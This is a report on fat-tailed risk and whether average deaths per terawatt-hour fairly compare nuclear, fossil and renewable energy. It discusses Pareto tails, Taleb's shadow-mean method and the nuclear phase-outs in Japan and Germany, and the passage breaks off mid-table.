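# Fat-tailed risk and the limits of deaths per terawatt-hour in comparing energy sources

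## What deaths per terawatt-hour measures and what a fat tail is

Deaths per terawatt-hour measures how dangerous an electricity source is by dividing the deaths attributed to it by the electricity it produced. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. In a widely read ranking, Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts nuclear power's death rate level with those of wind and solar and far below those of coal, oil and gas.

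Critics respond that an average is the wrong measure when a few rare disasters can cause most of the harm. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the general rule that one should never compare a quantity whose total depends on its extremes with one whose total does not. His example of a comparison to avoid is Ebola with falls from ladders. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, make a related argument about nuclear accidents, whose harm they measure in dollars.

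Three accidents come up often in this dispute. In April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine melted down and exploded. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people left the surrounding area. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China failed, killing about 171,000 people by Our World in Data's count.

### The fraction and what goes into it

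For nuclear power, Our World in Data adds 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and divides by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. The result is a little under 0.03 deaths per TWh, or about one death for every 35 TWh.

Dividing deaths by electricity output makes it possible to compare industries of different sizes. Fossil fuels still supply about 60% of the world's electricity, so they would kill more people in total than wind power even if they were no more dangerous per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is also what people want from all of these sources, so it is a more natural denominator than the number of plants or workers. Accident researchers often use a larger unit, the gigawatt-electric-year (GWe-year), which is one gigawatt of output for a year, or 8.76 TWh. To convert a death rate per TWh to one per GWe-year, multiply it by 8.76.

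The numerator involves more judgement. Air pollution accounts for most of the deaths from coal, and because researchers can't identify the individual victims, they estimate the number using models that link pollution to mortality. Workplace accidents in mining, transport, construction and maintenance leave records. Large accidents do too, but their death tolls can remain unsettled for decades, because radiation can cause cancer long after the event and because people die from the stress and disruption of evacuation.

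The nuclear rate above depends heavily on which of the Fukushima deaths are counted. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) lists one death from radiation, a worker with lung cancer, and 2,313 from the evacuation. The evacuation deaths make up 84% of all the deaths in the nuclear rate, so leaving them out would make the rate about six times lower. It is also reasonable to blame part of the disruption on the tsunami, which would give a rate between the two.

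The fraction leaves out other harms altogether. Our World in Data does not count deaths from climate change or the health effects of radiation exposure from mining metals and minerals. It also excludes the roughly 200 deaths from the 1957 Kyshtym disaster in the Soviet Union, because that site made plutonium for weapons. Lost homes, abandoned land and clean-up bills are not counted either. Wheatley and colleagues measure accidents in dollars partly for this reason, and they cite an argument from the years after Chernobyl that fatalities are an "incomplete, if not misleading" metric. But an accident can be very expensive and kill few people. Fukushima cost about $166 billion by their figures, and its radiation has killed one known person, so a finding about the distribution of costs cannot be applied to the distribution of deaths without further argument.

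The published rates were also calculated in different ways. Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2026) takes its fossil fuel rates from a 2007 paper on European power plants. Its wind and solar rates are based on a database of accidents from 1990 to 2013. Our World in Data calculated the nuclear and hydropower rates itself, for the period 1965 to 2021. A difference between the rates for two energy sources can therefore reflect a difference in method or period.

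### Routine risk and fat-tailed risk

Suppose an energy source kills about 10,000 people a year in separate, unrelated accidents. The CDC, the US public health agency, treats death counts as draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. In that model, the standard error of a count is its square root. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so chance typically moves the yearly total by about 1%, and roughly 19 years in 20 will have between 9,800 and 10,200 deaths. One year's total is therefore a very good estimate of the next year's.

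Better records do not remove this variation. A complete register of deaths has no sampling error, as the CDC's *Health, United States* points out, but the count still varies at random. The variation matters more when the numbers are small. A count of 100 deaths a year typically varies by about 10. Real totals also change as mines get safer or power plants get cleaner. The risk is routine because no single accident can shift the total much.

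Hydropower accidents killed about 176,000 people from 1965 to 2021, and the 1975 Banqiao dam failure accounts for 97% of those deaths. The average is about 3,100 deaths a year with Banqiao included and fewer than 90 without it, and neither average is close to the death toll in 1975.

Taleb uses height and wealth to illustrate the difference between these two kinds of risk. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unusual, the most likely explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is something like $35,999,000 and $1,000. Deaths from dam failures add up like wealth, in that one failure can account for most of the total, whereas deaths from routine accidents add up like height. A distribution like that of wealth has a fat tail, meaning that very large events are common enough to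 supply much of the total. This report uses "heavy tail" in the same sense.

### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Its survival function, which is the chance that an event turns out larger than x, is

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α), for x of at least x_min

Here x_min is the smallest size at which the law applies, and α (alpha) is the tail exponent. Doubling x multiplies the chance of exceeding x by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value. In one of Taleb's examples, 1 person in 250 has more than $2 million, 1 in 1,000 has more than $4 million and 1 in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, so α is 2.

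A lower α means a fatter tail, and the effect is large. The table shows what three values of α would imply for accidents that kill at least 10 people.

| α | Chance of more than 100 deaths | More than 1,000 | More than 10,000 | Mean deaths | Variance | Share of all deaths in the worst 1% of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | 17 | finite | 6% |
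| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 30 | infinite | 22% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 126 | infinite | infinite | tends to 100% as accidents accumulate |

*Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) gives the general rule that the average of X^k is finite only if k is less than α. The mean is the case k = 1, so it is finite only if α is above 1. The variance depends on the average of X^2, so it is finite only if α is above 2.

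We can see why by splitting the possible accidents into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and so on. Each band's contribution to the mean is roughly proportional to the size of its accidents times their probability. Moving up one band makes the accidents 10 times larger and 10^α times less likely, so it multiplies the contribution by 10^(1−α). If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. If α is exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, about 23 deaths in this example, so the sum grows without limit. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before it, and the sum grows even faster. The variance depends on the squared sizes, so it is finite only if α is above 2.

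Any real list of accidents has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that, when the mean is infinite, the average of one sample is not a reliable guide to the average of the next, because a sample will occasionally contain an enormous event. (Newman's exponent is one larger than the α used here, so his dividing lines are at 2 and 3.) The largest event also grows as the record gets longer, roughly in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1/α. Ten times as many accidents make the worst one about 2.5 times as large if α is 2.5, and about 27 times as large if α is 0.7.

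No accident can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite, but its value depends heavily on the maximum possible toll, which nobody has observed. For the bottom row of the table, the mean is about 500 deaths if the toll is capped at 100,000 and about 1,000 if it is capped at a million.

Exponents this low appear in the literature. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, fitted an α of about 0.7 to the monetary losses from 99 nuclear events. In a pure Pareto model with an α of 0.4, the largest event makes up about 60% of all the damage. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applies this relationship to monetary damage from nuclear accidents.

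### Recognising a power law on a graph

Taking logarithms of the survival function gives

log P(X > x) = α log x_min − α log x

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. Looking for that line is the common first check for a Pareto tail.

An exponential distribution has a thin tail, and its curve bends downward more and more steeply. If an exponential also starts at 10 deaths and has the same mean as the middle row of the table, 30, its chance of exceeding 1,000 deaths is about 1 in 3 × 10^21, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the Pareto. A reasonable amount of data would be enough to tell the two distributions apart.

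The lognormal, a distribution in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, is harder to distinguish from a Pareto. Its line bends too, but gently. Consider a lognormal with a median of 10 deaths and a standard deviation of 2 on the natural log scale. Raising the threshold from 10 deaths to 100 divides the chance of exceeding it by about 4, raising it from 100 to 1,000 divides the chance by about 12, and raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 divides the chance by about 39. With a Pareto, each tenfold increase would divide the chance by the same factor. Over a short range of noisy data, the lognormal's curve is easy to mistake for a straight line.

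*Are your data really Pareto distributed?* plots the 118 largest of 500 random numbers drawn from a lognormal distribution that is not especially fat-tailed. On logarithmic axes, they look like a textbook Pareto tail. They also look Pareto on a second popular graph, which plots the average excess over a threshold against the threshold. Telling the two distributions apart on that graph takes more than 10,000 observations on average, and Wheatley and colleagues had 216 nuclear events. The distinction matters because a lognormal always has a finite mean and variance, whereas a Pareto may have neither.

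### Rare, large and fat-tailed

People often confuse these three properties. A rare event can be small. Helicopters seldom hit wind turbines, and a collision kills only the few people on board or nearby. An event with a large death toll need not come from a fat tail. Taleb's example is an airliner crash, which kills perhaps 100 to 400 people. The number of seats limits how many people are aboard, and one crash does not set off others.

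A distribution has a fat tail when the chance of an event falls slowly as its size goes up. This does not mean that bad events happen often, and moderately bad ones tend to become less common. In a bell curve, 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean, while Taleb puts the share at 75% to 95% for fat-tailed distributions like those in financial markets. The two distributions with a mean of 30 deaths show the same pattern, since about 37% of accidents from the exponential kill more than 30 people, compared with 19% from the Pareto. The fat-tailed source would therefore probably seem safer to someone watching for a few years.

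Nor does a fat tail make a source dangerous on its own. As long as the mean is finite,

expected deaths per TWh = accidents per TWh × mean deaths per accident

The tail exponent affects only the last term. If accidents kill 30 people on average and one happens every 1,000 TWh, the expected rate is 0.03 deaths per TWh no matter how fat the tail is, which is about the same as the published nuclear rate. A source with a thin tail and frequent small accidents can easily have a higher rate.

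### Low estimates and well-calibrated ones

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance. Similarly, a researcher who gives 90% ranges for many quantities, such as death rates, is well calibrated if about 90% of those ranges contain the true value. This doesn't depend on whether the death rates are high or low.

Nuclear power has a low death rate, but the rate is poorly known. The confirmed toll from Chernobyl is below 100. Our World in Data puts the full toll at 300 to 500, the World Health Organization estimated up to 4,000 in 2005, and other reports from the early 2000s ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. The higher estimates are based on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Replacing the 433 Chernobyl deaths used in the nuclear rate with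 60,000 would raise that rate more than twentyfold.

By contrast, the imaginary source with 10,000 independent deaths a year has a high toll that is known to within about 1% if the register is complete. Coal's toll is also steady, but no register counts its deaths, so they have to be estimated with models. Its published rate is about 25 deaths per TWh. According to Our World in Data, the true global figure could be 4 to 9 times higher, because the underlying study used relatively clean European plants and older models of how air pollution affects health. Chance hardly affects a toll that large, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the models.

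Taleb stresses that when tails are fat, a forecaster can be well calibrated about how often disasters happen and still be badly wrong about how much harm they do. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that an accident with more than 1,000 deaths happens once a century. Under a bell curve, most events beyond a high threshold are only slightly larger than it. Under a Pareto distribution, their average size is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, which is 3,000 deaths if α is 1.5 and 11,000 if α is 1.1. Two forecasters could therefore both be right about the frequency and still differ almost fourfold on the expected number of deaths.

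## The case for comparing energy sources by average deaths

People need electricity from somewhere, so the practical question is how many would die with each source. Hannah Ritchie, who writes about energy at Our World in Data, answers it with an imaginary European town, Euroville, whose 150,000 residents use one terawatt-hour a year. If Euroville ran entirely on coal, at least 25 people would die early every year, most of them from air pollution. Oil would kill about 18 people a year and gas about 3. Wind would kill one person about every 25 years, nuclear one every 33 years, and solar one every 50 years.

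If every death matters equally, the town should want the source with the lowest expected number of deaths, and it shouldn't matter whether people die one at a time or all at once. An average also corrects for how memorable some deaths are. Most people have heard of Chernobyl, but nobody can name the Euroville residents killed by the coal plant. *Perfectly Safe Energy Doesn't Exist*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, similarly argues that people treat battery accidents as unrepresentative of electric vehicles but don't show the same leniency towards every energy technology.

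Ritchie sees no conflict between safety and climate policy, because the sources with the lowest death rates also emit the least greenhouse gas. Coal emits more than a hundred times as much as nuclear power per unit of electricity. In her view, the choice between nuclear power and renewables matters much less than whether countries stop burning fossil fuels.

### Where the rates come from

Ritchie took some of the rates from two papers and calculated the others herself. The fossil fuel rates come from *Electricity generation and health* (2007), a review by Markandya and Wilkinson in the medical journal *The Lancet*. It uses a fuel-cycle method, which adds up the harm from every stage of production, from extracting the fuel to disposing of the waste. The wind and solar rates come from *Balancing safety with sustainability* (2016), for which Sovacool, Andersen and colleagues compiled a dataset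 of accidents at low-carbon energy facilities from academic databases and news reports.

| Energy source | Deaths per TWh | Origin of the rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Markandya and Wilkinson | Europe, air pollution and accidents |
| Oil | 18.4 | Markandya and Wilkinson | Europe, air pollution and accidents |
| Gas | 2.8 | Markandya and Wilkinson | Europe, air pollution and accidents |
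| Hydropower | 1.3 | Ritchie's calculation | World, accidents, 1965–2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | Sovacool and colleagues | Accidents, 1990–2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Ritchie's calculation | World, Chernobyl and Fukushima, 1965–2021 |
| Solar | 0.02 | Sovacool and colleagues | Accidents, 1990–2013 |

The nuclear rate is based on 433 deaths attributed to Chernobyl and 2,314 attributed to Fukushima. Our World in Data's article on nuclear energy divides the Chernobyl figure into three parts. The explosion and acute radiation syndrome killed 30 people within weeks. Ritchie also counts all 19 people who survived the syndrome but had died by 2006, although most died of causes unrelated to radiation. The remaining 384 are estimated deaths from thyroid cancer among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation linked about a quarter of 19,233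 such cancers to the accident, or roughly 4,800 cases. Ritchie assumed that 2% to 8% of these patients would die and used the top of that range.

The figure of 0.03 deaths per TWh therefore consists entirely of deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, so it is wrong to object that it ignores them. Several of the choices behind the figure also raise it, including attributing every evacuation death at Fukushima to the reactors. One choice lowers it, since Ritchie counts no deaths from low radiation doses in the wider population. The much higher estimates of Chernobyl's toll consist mostly of such deaths.

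Ritchie treated hydropower the same way. Sovacool and colleagues give a rate for 1990 to 2013, which leaves out some very large dam failures. Ritchie used their list of accidents to go back to 1965 and added a 2018 dam collapse in Laos that killed 71 people. Her total of about 176,000 deaths over 138,175 TWh gives a rate of 1.3 deaths per TWh, or 0.04 without the Banqiao disaster.

These figures are still current. Ritchie last revised the death rates in July 2022, and the chart's data page listed the same sources in May 2026.

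### Which differences are large enough to trust

Coal causes nearly 900 times as many deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) as nuclear power, and gas about 100 times as many. The fossil fuel rates are uncertain, but not nearly enough to account for the difference. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) reproduces Markandya and Wilkinson's ranges, which run from about a quarter of the central estimate to four times it. The bottom of the range for gas is 0.7 deaths per TWh, still about 25 times the nuclear rate. Reactors would have to have killed around 270,000 people since 1965 to match the central estimate for gas.

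The European death rates understate the harm from fossil fuels in two ways. They exclude countries with dirtier plants, such as China, where Markandya and Wilkinson put coal at 77 deaths per TWh. They also exclude people who fall seriously ill and survive. Kharecha and Hansen report about ten serious illnesses for every death from fossil fuels, and about three for every death from nuclear power.

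Ritchie calls attempts to rank nuclear, wind and solar power against each other "misguided", because the uncertainties around their death rates probably overlap. Markandya and Wilkinson's estimate for nuclear power, 0.074 deaths per TWh, is more than twice Ritchie's, which is a larger gap than the factor of two between wind and solar.

Part of the discrepancy comes from what each counted. Markandya and Wilkinson included workplace accidents, which account for 0.02 deaths per TWh, about a quarter of their nuclear rate. Ritchie's nuclear rate includes no routine workplace deaths, but her wind and solar rates do, because Sovacool and colleagues looked for accidents of every size. Adding the missing workplace deaths would raise her nuclear rate to about 0.05 and move it from just below wind to just above it. This would make almost no difference to Euroville, which would lose one person every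 20 years instead of one every 33.

The wind and solar data also have problems. Sovacool and colleagues define an accident as an unintentional event at an energy facility that kills at least one person or causes at least $50,000 of property damage. It isn't always obvious which events belong to which technology. Their database includes deaths from a water tank that burst during a construction test at a solar factory, and Ritchie doubts whether these should be attributed to solar power. The researchers also searched only reports available in English, so they may have missed accidents reported only in other languages.

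The series stops in 2013, before the world built most of the wind turbines and solar panels it now uses. The rates could have fallen since then as crews gained experience, or risen as projects moved to places with weaker safety rules. Ritchie writes that nobody has extended the database, but newer accident data exist. *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost of major energy accidents* (Kim, Ryu and Sovacool, 2021) analysed 4,450 accidents across eleven energy systems up to 2018. Our World in Data's rates do not yet use that work.

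Markandya and Wilkinson warned that researchers had studied the health effects of renewables less fully than those of conventional sources, though the effects of wind and solar seemed small. I would be surprised if better data raised the death rate of either close to that of gas, which is 70 times the rate for wind.

### Counting the deaths from what replaces a plant

A death rate matters most when somebody has a decision to make, such as whether to close a reactor. People will go on using electricity afterwards, so the effect on deaths depends on what makes up the lost output:

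extra deaths = lost output in TWh × (death rate of the replacement − death rate of the closed plant)

At the published rates, replacing a large reactor that produces 8 TWh a year with coal power would cause about 197 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas would cause about 22. Replacing it with wind power would change the expected toll by about a tenth of a death a year, far less than the uncertainty in the rates. The average is therefore a strong reason to keep a reactor open while coal plants are still running, but no reason to prefer a new reactor to a new wind farm.

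Kharecha and Hansen applied this reasoning to nuclear power worldwide from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that without reactors, countries would have burned coal in place of those that ran at more than 65% of their capacity, and gas in place of the rest. That works out at about 95% coal and 5% gas. With their rate for coal, which averages hard coal and the dirtier brown coal, the calculation for a typical terawatt-hour is

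0.95 × 28.7 + 0.05 × 2.8 − 0.07 = 27 deaths avoided

"Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power" (2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused 4,900 between 1971 and 2009. The paper suggests that even 4,900 is much too high, because it relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest doses of radiation add to cancer risk.

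The assumption about coal accounts for most of the 1.84 million. If gas had replaced every reactor, the same method would give about 180,000 deaths prevented. Kharecha and Hansen accept that nobody can know exactly what countries would have burned. They also project that nuclear power would prevent 420,000 to 7 million deaths from 2010 to 2050, but they call these figures upper limits because renewables could replace some of the reactors. Still, 180,000 is far more than 4,900, and adding the deaths from the Fukushima accident, which happened after the period they studied, would barely affect the comparison.

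### What happened when Japan and Germany closed reactors

Japan stopped all nuclear generation within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuels to replace it. Electricity prices rose by around 10% in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and by up to 40% in regions that had depended on it. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these regional differences to study how higher prices affected health. Households cut their electricity use one to two months after prices went up, especially in winter, and deaths from very cold weather then rose.

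In a summary under the same title, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the toll at at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of its population. They concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident, but this depends on which figures are compared. They used an estimate of 1,232 evacuation deaths, while Ritchie uses 2,313, well above the toll they found in the cities. If the shutdown caused deaths at the same rate in the rest of the country, the national toll would be about 4,600, but they had no data outside those cities. The abstract of the journal version, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports more deaths in cold weather but no longer compares them with the accident's toll.

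*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the same shutdown also caused deaths from heat. The Japanese government had responded to the power shortage by urging people to save electricity, with different targets for different regions. Mortality rose where and when the campaigns asked for larger savings, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Prices explained little of the drop in consumption. Neidell and colleagues had found only small effects from heat, so the two teams agree that the shutdown killed people but disagree about how.

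None of these deaths would appear in a table of deaths per terawatt-hour, because they came from using less electricity, not from producing it. Japan's government might have prevented many of them during the shortage by subsidising heating or telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on.

The German evidence bears more directly on the argument from death rates, since most of the harm came from burning coal. Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses a machine learning model, trained on hourly data about power plants, electricity demand, fuel prices and weather, to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. It then estimates the deaths from the extra pollution.

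The closures removed about 53 TWh of nuclear output a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more and gas plants 8.3 TWh more, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the additional air pollution killed 1,100 people a year, or about 21 per TWh of lost nuclear output. Hard coal caused roughly 80% of the harm, which implies about 31 deaths per TWh of extra coal power, reasonably close to Markandya and Wilkinson's 24.6.

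The estimated number of deaths depends on the method. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the monetary value of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year. The monitor-based estimate counts only people living within 20 km of a fossil fuel plant, so it probably misses some of the harm. When they instead assumed that the phase-out had led Germany to generate an extra 30 TWh a year from renewables by 2017, the air pollution damage fell to $7.6 billion.

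Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) later published a revised version under the same title, lowering the estimated total cost from $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Most of that cost still came from air pollution deaths. Deschenes (2022) adds in *Out of phase* that the shift towards coal and imports persisted through 2019. Some campaigners use much larger numbers. WePlanet (2026), a group that supports nuclear power, attributes 24,000 early deaths to the phase-out, but assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023. In Jarvis and colleagues' model, hard coal replaced only a little over half.

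If Germany had kept its reactors open, the wind turbines and solar panels that replaced them could have displaced coal instead. People often object that renewables filled the gap, and Grist, an environmental news site, reported that renewable output did grow by more than enough to do so from 2011 to 2017. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, had a different criticism. He told Grist that coal was already obviously more harmful than nuclear power, and that the study left aside the more important question of how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. Average death rates can't settle that question, because the alternatives to nuclear power would then have rates about as low as its own.

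Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely a nuclear accident would have to be for the closures to break even. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost are around $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even only if it prevented a one in three chance of such an accident during that time. The lower costs in the published version would bring this down to between 10% and 25%. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were about as dangerous as average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years would be at most 1%.

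This calculation assumes the accident would be the size of Fukushima. If it cost ten times as much, the break-even chance would fall from one in three to one in thirty. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently risk-averse government could reasonably choose the phase-out to avoid the worst outcomes, even if it expected the phase-out to do more harm on average.

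## The case that averages understate rare catastrophes

The accident records behind Our World in Data's ranking cover only a few decades. Critics argue that if a source's accidents are fat-tailed, a record that short will usually make the source look safer than it is. The argument has four steps:

1. The death tolls of the source's accidents have a fat tail.
2. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from accidents so rare that a short record probably contains none of them.
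3. The average of such a record is usually below the true mean.
4. A low death rate in the record is therefore only weak evidence that the true rate is low.

Step 1 is a factual claim that could be true of dams and false of wind turbines. The other steps follow by arithmetic, but how much they matter depends on the tail exponent, α.

Taleb makes the argument in general terms, using mainly epidemics, wars and financial markets as examples. *Nuclear power is good*, a blog post from Strata of the World, describes a popular version about energy and tries to refute it. According to that version, nuclear power only seems safe because its accidents are so rare that they drop out of the statistics.

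### A record of 100 accidents

Suppose the death tolls of an energy source's accidents follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 10 deaths and an α of 1.2. The true mean is 10 × 1.2 / (1.2 − 1), or 60 deaths per accident. The table shows how much of that mean comes from accidents of different sizes.

| Deaths in the accident | Share of accidents | Expected number in a record of 100 | Contribution to the mean |
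|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 94% | 94 | 22.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 6 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 270 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| More than 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 0.002 | 9.5 |

Only 1 accident in 250 kills more than 1,000 people, but these accidents account for 24 of the 60 deaths in the mean, or 40%. The chance that a record of 100 accidents contains none of them is (1 − 1/250)^100, or about 67%. The average in such a record is about 36 deaths, the sum of the first two rows, which is about 40% too low even if every death is counted correctly.

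The remaining third of the records average about 108 deaths, because each contains at least one very large accident. The average across both groups is exactly 60, so the record's average is statistically unbiased. Taleb (2020) accepts this in *What You See and What You Don't See* but adds that any single record is more likely than not to fall short. In the example, about five records in six have an average below 60, and it usually takes an accident with about 2,400 deaths to lift the average to that level.

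A longer record hardly improves those odds. As the number of accidents grows, the chance that the average falls short approaches 1/α, which is 83% here. Taleb found about 80% in a simulation of 1,000 observations with an α of 1.25, consistent with this limit. The typical shortfall shrinks with more accidents, but very slowly.

### What happens when α is 1

If α falls to 1, the mean is infinite and the average of the record never settles. Across many records of 100 accidents each, the median of the averages is roughly 64 deaths. It is about 87 for records of 1,000 accidents and 110 for 10,000, and it keeps rising by 23 with every tenfold increase in the number of accidents.

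The average also rises in jumps. Suppose that after 100 accidents it is 64 deaths per accident, and the next accident kills 10,000 people. The average jumps to about 162, then falls slowly for years as smaller accidents are added. Someone who looked at the figures during those years might conclude that the industry was getting safer, even though the risk hadn't changed.

The data may not show whether α is above or below 1. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, writes that deciding whether a mean is finite is fundamentally difficult. One of his examples is a set of 40 windstorm losses. Earlier researchers fitted Pareto distributions to them with an α between 0.6 and 0.8, and standard tests did not reject the fit. Klar's own method gives an α of 0.79 for all 40 losses, 1.26 for the 15 largest and 2.89 for the 10 largest, so he concludes that a single Pareto distribution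 is the wrong model. The first value implies an infinite mean, and the last implies a finite mean and variance.

### Harm beyond the largest accident on record

Taleb splits the true mean into two parts. One comes from accidents up to the size of the largest on record, and the other, the hidden mean, comes from anything larger. For a Pareto distribution, the hidden share after n accidents is on average about

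Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard mathematical function whose value here is about 0.93. With an α of 1.2, 43% of the mean lies beyond the largest of 100 accidents. The share is still 29% after 1,000 accidents and 20% after 10,000. Halving it takes 64 times as many accidents.

The understatement comes from how far fat-tailed sources exceed their old records, not from how often they break them. After 100 accidents, the chance that the next one is the largest yet is 1 in 101 for any continuous distribution. With a bell curve, the excess is so small that the hidden part of the mean after 100 observations is only about 2.5% of a standard deviation.

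An engineer who builds a levee to withstand only the worst flood on record, for example, is treating anything worse as impossible. But, as Taleb points out, that flood must have exceeded the previous record, so a levee designed the same way before it happened would not have been built to withstand it.

Taleb also calculates how many observations it takes to estimate a mean reliably. Thirty are enough for a bell curve, but the same reduction in error takes about 740 for a one-sided distribution with an α of 1.5, and 1.9 million with an α of 1.25. No energy industry has had that many large accidents, or could keep operating if it did.

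### How little a quiet record proves

The energy source in the worked example has a true mean of 60 deaths per accident. Suppose a second source has the same small accidents but physically can't kill more than 1,000 people at once, so its true mean is 36. An analyst has a record of 100 accidents from one of the two sources, and none killed more than 1,000 people.

The second, safer source always produces a record like that, and the first does so 67% of the time. An analyst who began by thinking the two equally likely should therefore move only to odds of 60:40 in favour of the safer one. The record would have to contain about 750 accidents, none of them large, to be 20 times as likely under the safer source.

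Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use similar reasoning against the claim that war has declined. In their data, conflicts with more than 5 million casualties began about 93 years apart on average, so they don't think sixty years without one is enough to show a change. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of sixty quiet years is about 52%.

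Taleb argues that one enormous event can rule out a thin tail, but no run of ordinary events can rule out a fat one unless people understand the process well. For example, we know without a long accident record that a falling wind turbine can't kill 10,000 people, because the physics and the number of people nearby rule it out. Step 4 of the argument is therefore strongest for technologies whose worst case is hard to bound from physics and exposure alone.

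### The shadow mean

When an average is unreliable, researchers can instead estimate the shape of the distribution and calculate the mean from that. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, call the result the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

For a simple Pareto distribution there are two stages. The analyst first estimates α from all the accidents:

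estimated α = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

The shadow mean is then x_min × α/(α − 1). The logarithms in the first formula keep a giant accident from dominating it. If the minimum is 10 deaths, an accident with 10,000 deaths counts only three times as much as one with 100. The analyst can therefore use the many small accidents to estimate how quickly the tail falls away, then extend that pattern to sizes nobody has seen.

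Taleb argues that this works much better than averaging the record directly. It avoids the usual shortfall, but the answer is still very imprecise when α is close to 1. With 100 accidents and a true α of 1.2, the standard error of the estimated α is about 0.12. An estimate one standard error too low gives a mean of 135 deaths, and one standard error too high gives 41. At two standard errors, the range is from 33 deaths to infinity. The calculation also relies on large accidents following the same pattern as small ones, but in Klar's windstorm data the pattern changed among the largest losses.

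To keep the mean finite, Taleb and Cirillo choose an upper limit on the toll, H, and stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. If L is the lower limit, a toll of y becomes

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

Tolls far below H barely change. A toll equal to 1% of H, for example, grows by about half a percent. As a toll approaches H, its stretched value z rises without limit, so the analyst can fit an ordinary unbounded fat tail to z. Converting the fitted distribution back to the original scale gives a finite mean, even if the fitted α is below 1.

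Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, after scaling the casualties to the world population of 2015. They found an α of about 0.63. With H set at 7.2 billion people, the shadow mean for conflicts above 145,000 casualties was 36.9 million, compared with 17.7 million for the plain average. The ratio of the shadow mean to the plain average ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 across the thresholds they tried. A table in Taleb's book, also based on work with Cirillo, has ratios between 3.3 and 3.8. Both sets of ratios support the claim that the plain average is too low, but the size of the shortfall differs.

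The choice of H also matters. Raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb consider that a minor change and say their conclusions hold as long as H keeps the same order of magnitude. World population is a natural limit for war deaths, so the order of magnitude is clear. The limit for a dam or a reactor depends on how many people live nearby, how much warning they get and how bad a failure can physically be, so experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

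The next table shows the effect on the mean for accidents that kill at least 10 people. Any accident that would have exceeded the limit counts as killing exactly that number.

| Largest possible toll | Mean if α is 1.2 | Mean if α is 1 | Mean if α is 0.8 |
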